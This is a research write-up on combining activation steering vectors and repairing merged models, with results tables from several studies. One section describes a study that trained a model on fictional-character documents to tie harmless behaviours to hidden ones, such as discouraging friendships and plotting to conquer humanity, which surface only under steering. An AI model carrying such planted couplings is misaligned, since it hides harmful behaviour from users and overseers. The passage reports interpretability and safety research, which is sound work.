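Most of the improvement comes from setting values instead of adding vectors. Setting both coordinates together makes the order irrelevant but doesn't reduce interference further on average, since the two sensitivities already average 0.67 when one trait is set after the other.

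Setting a single trait's value to $c$ can be written as

$$x' = x - (u\cdot x)\,u + c\,u$$

The method projects out the direction and then adds a constant, which amounts to a rank-one weight change plus a bias. Part of its success may therefore come from giving steering some of the input dependence that weight changes already have.

### Behaviours can spill over without overlap

If overlapping directions cause one behaviour to bring out another, removing the overlap should prevent this. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to link unrelated behaviours, using documents about fictional characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Another loves owls and acacia trees, and a third studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity.

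The trained model showed none of these behaviours by default. But steering it towards the first behaviour of a pair also brought out the second. Hahm and colleagues then made a steering vector for the second behaviour and removed its direction from the first vector:

$$v_A' = v_A - (\hat v_B \cdot v_A)\,\hat v_B$$

The table shows the highest rate of the second behaviour that they found at any layer and strength:

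| Steered behaviour → second behaviour | Original vector | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Owls → acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quantum mechanics → conquering humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Rubber-duck style → ending friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the overlap between the two steering vectors made almost no difference. The rates seem to come from only ten questions per behaviour, so a change of ten percentage points may reflect a single answer. The same steering did not bring out the second behaviour in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the link between the behaviours must come from what the weights learned. Later layers can turn the rubber-duck direction into advice against friendship, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

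Hahm and colleagues created these links deliberately, and most pairs of behaviours are probably less tightly connected. The test is also less informative if the vectors already barely overlapped. Still, it shows that perpendicular steering vectors don't guarantee separate behaviours. Cao and colleagues similarly found that the cosine similarity of two task vectors did not predict how well they would merge.

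Hahm and colleagues did break the link by changing the weights: after they trained the model not to show the second behaviour, fine-tuning on the first no longer brought it out. They tested this fix only with fine-tuning, and it requires knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance.

### Activity on the wrong inputs

Weight disentanglement requires each task vector to leave other tasks' inputs alone, which a constant steering vector can't do because it is always on. Gurgurov and colleagues give each steering vector a gate that sets its strength from the current activation:

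$$h' = h + (w\cdot h + b)\,\hat v$$

The steering vector $\hat v$ is a difference in means scaled to length 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, using example answers that show the desired behaviour. The term $(w\cdot h)\,\hat v$ has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update whose output direction is fixed in advance, and $b\,\hat v$ is an ordinary steering vector.

Gurgurov and colleagues compared several ways to train the gates for two behaviours, on 126 combinations of a language and a second behaviour, in nine models. Their overall score falls sharply if the score for either behaviour, or for relevance to the question, is low.

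| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Written prompt | 72.4 |

This is a large improvement, and gates trained together scored at least 77 in every model. But not all of the improvement comes from reducing interference. Gates also improved single behaviours, by 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Gates trained together also learn from answers that show both behaviours together, which the constant vectors never use. Like HeRD-Merging, the method loses some of the convenience of stored vectors, because each combination needs its own training.

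A better test of activity on the wrong inputs is whether steering harms unrelated tasks. Gurgurov and colleagues gave two steered Llama models multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| One constant vector | 62.3% |
| One gated vector | 68.1% |
| Two constant vectors | 41.6% |
| Two gated vectors, trained together | 63.9% |

With two behaviours, the gates avoided about three-quarters of the damage. Disentangled task vectors and gated steering vectors are the closest match between a merging fix and a steering fix, because both limit side effects by making the vector's effect depend on the input.

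In Llama 3.1 8B, training the gates together raised the average product of their strengths from 0.08 to 0.46, so the two vectors were more often strong at the same time rather than at different times. The gates had the same sign at 39% of layer and token positions, compared with 71% when trained separately. A negative gate pushes against the behaviour its vector is meant to produce, perhaps because the other vector has already pushed the activation too far.

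The steering vectors had low cosine similarity with one another, so there was little overlap to remove. Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the combined vector's strength was 79% of the sum of the two separate strengths, up from 77% with separate gates, and interpret this as less cancellation. But the percentage also rises when the two strengths are less equal. For perpendicular vectors, it is 71% if they are equally strong and 79% if one is about three times as strong as the other. The increase could therefore come from a larger difference in strength.

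### Shifted inputs to later layers

A steering vector that works well alone may fail when another vector has already changed the activations it acts on. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) addresses this by fitting the vectors in sequence. For each Big Five trait, it trains a linear classifier to tell activations of high-trait text from those of low-trait text, and uses the classifier's weights as the steering vector. It trains each later classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered at random strengths by the earlier vectors.

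Difference-in-means vectors at the same layer would gain nothing from this procedure, because the earlier shift cancels:

$$\text{mean}(h_+ + \alpha v_1) - \text{mean}(h_- + \alpha v_1) = \text{mean}(h_+) - \text{mean}(h_-)$$

The random variation along $v_1$ can help a classifier because it is unrelated to the new trait, so the classifier learns to rely less on that direction.

Hoppe and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored its questionnaire answers from 1 to 5:

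| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Vectors fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

Fitting in sequence moved every trait further and damaged the text much less. Steering at random layers barely changed the traits, so the choice of layer mattered too.

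The cause of the improvement is less clear, because fitting the vectors in sequence also made them more nearly perpendicular. In the gate experiment, the steering vectors stayed fixed, but training the second gate with the first one active still raised the score from 64.8 to 78.3. This supports the idea that later interventions need to adapt to earlier ones, although those gates also learned from answers that combined the two behaviours.

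### Correcting a merged model's activations

Merged models have a similar problem, because every layer receives activations that other tasks' weight changes have already shifted. Yang and colleagues correct the result directly, with a method they call representation surgery. They run the merged model and a specialised model on the same unlabelled images and measure how far apart their final activations are. They then train a small network to predict the error, and subtract its prediction:

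$$z' = z - W_{\text{up}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,z)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two matrices are small, with a default rank of 16. This is activation steering with a vector that depends on the input, used to repair a merge.

On the eight image tasks, surgery raised the accuracy of the plain sum from 69.1% to 80.9% with ViT-B/32, and from 84.5% to 89.0% with ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/32, it also raised the accuracy of TIES from 72.9% to 83.1%, so resolving sign conflicts had not removed most of this error. Training the corrections requires the specialised models. Each task also has its own correction, so someone must know which task an input belongs to. Yang and colleagues trained the corrections on the test images, though without the labels.

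The method is less effective for models that generate text. In *DARTS*, Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026) merged versions of Llama 2 7B for instructions, mathematics and code, and measured the error at each token of a set of prompts. The error was often two to three times as large after the first hundred tokens as among the first fifty. They suggest that errors build up because the computation at each token depends on earlier tokens, which already contain errors.

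Their version of surgery adds a separate correction vector for each token position. It also changes the training to give more weight to tokens where the specialised model is unsure what comes next. The table gives the average score on tests of code, mathematics and instructions:

| Merging method | No correction | Original surgery | DARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
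| Plain sum | 38.2 | 37.6 | 42.3 |
| TIES | 12.9 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| DARE | 34.0 | 33.8 | 35.0 |

(TIES did very badly here even with the best of 42 settings.)

The original surgery appears to do nothing for the plain sum, but its score of 37.6 was the lowest of six training runs. Across all six, it averaged 40.6 and DARTS averaged 42.6, so both seem to help. Most of DARTS's advantage came from the new weighting, which raised the score from 37.6 to 41.4 in the first run. The error grows with position, but adding a vector to correct each position raised the score only a little more, to 42.3.

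### Does steering also build up over a long answer?

Sharma and colleagues did not test steering vectors, so their result can only suggest what might happen when a person adds one at every token. A constant vector need not accumulate in the same way. Attention takes a weighted average of what it reads from earlier tokens, with weights $a_i$ that sum to 1. If every token has the same shift $v$, and $W_V$ is the matrix that attention uses to read them, then

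$$\sum_i a_i W_V(h_i + v) = \sum_i a_i W_V h_i + W_V v$$

The extra term is the same for ten tokens as for a thousand, if we ignore normalisation and the effect of steering on the attention weights. This suggests that reading more tokens doesn't fully explain why errors grow in merged models.

The shift can grow as the answer gets longer if steering begins only with the answer, as in ORBIT. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and attention spreads evenly over all tokens so far. After 20 tokens of the answer, 17% of the attention goes to steered tokens, and after 300, 75% does. A coefficient that suits a short answer could then be too strong for a long one. The steered words also become part of the model's input, which could reinforce the behaviour further.

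Short tests, such as those of Hoppe and colleagues, who limited each generation to 20 tokens, would miss both effects. Researchers could check for them by scoring the beginning and end of long answers separately, and by comparing a constant coefficient with one that falls over the answer. Contextual gates might make this adjustment automatically, since they set the strength separately at each token.
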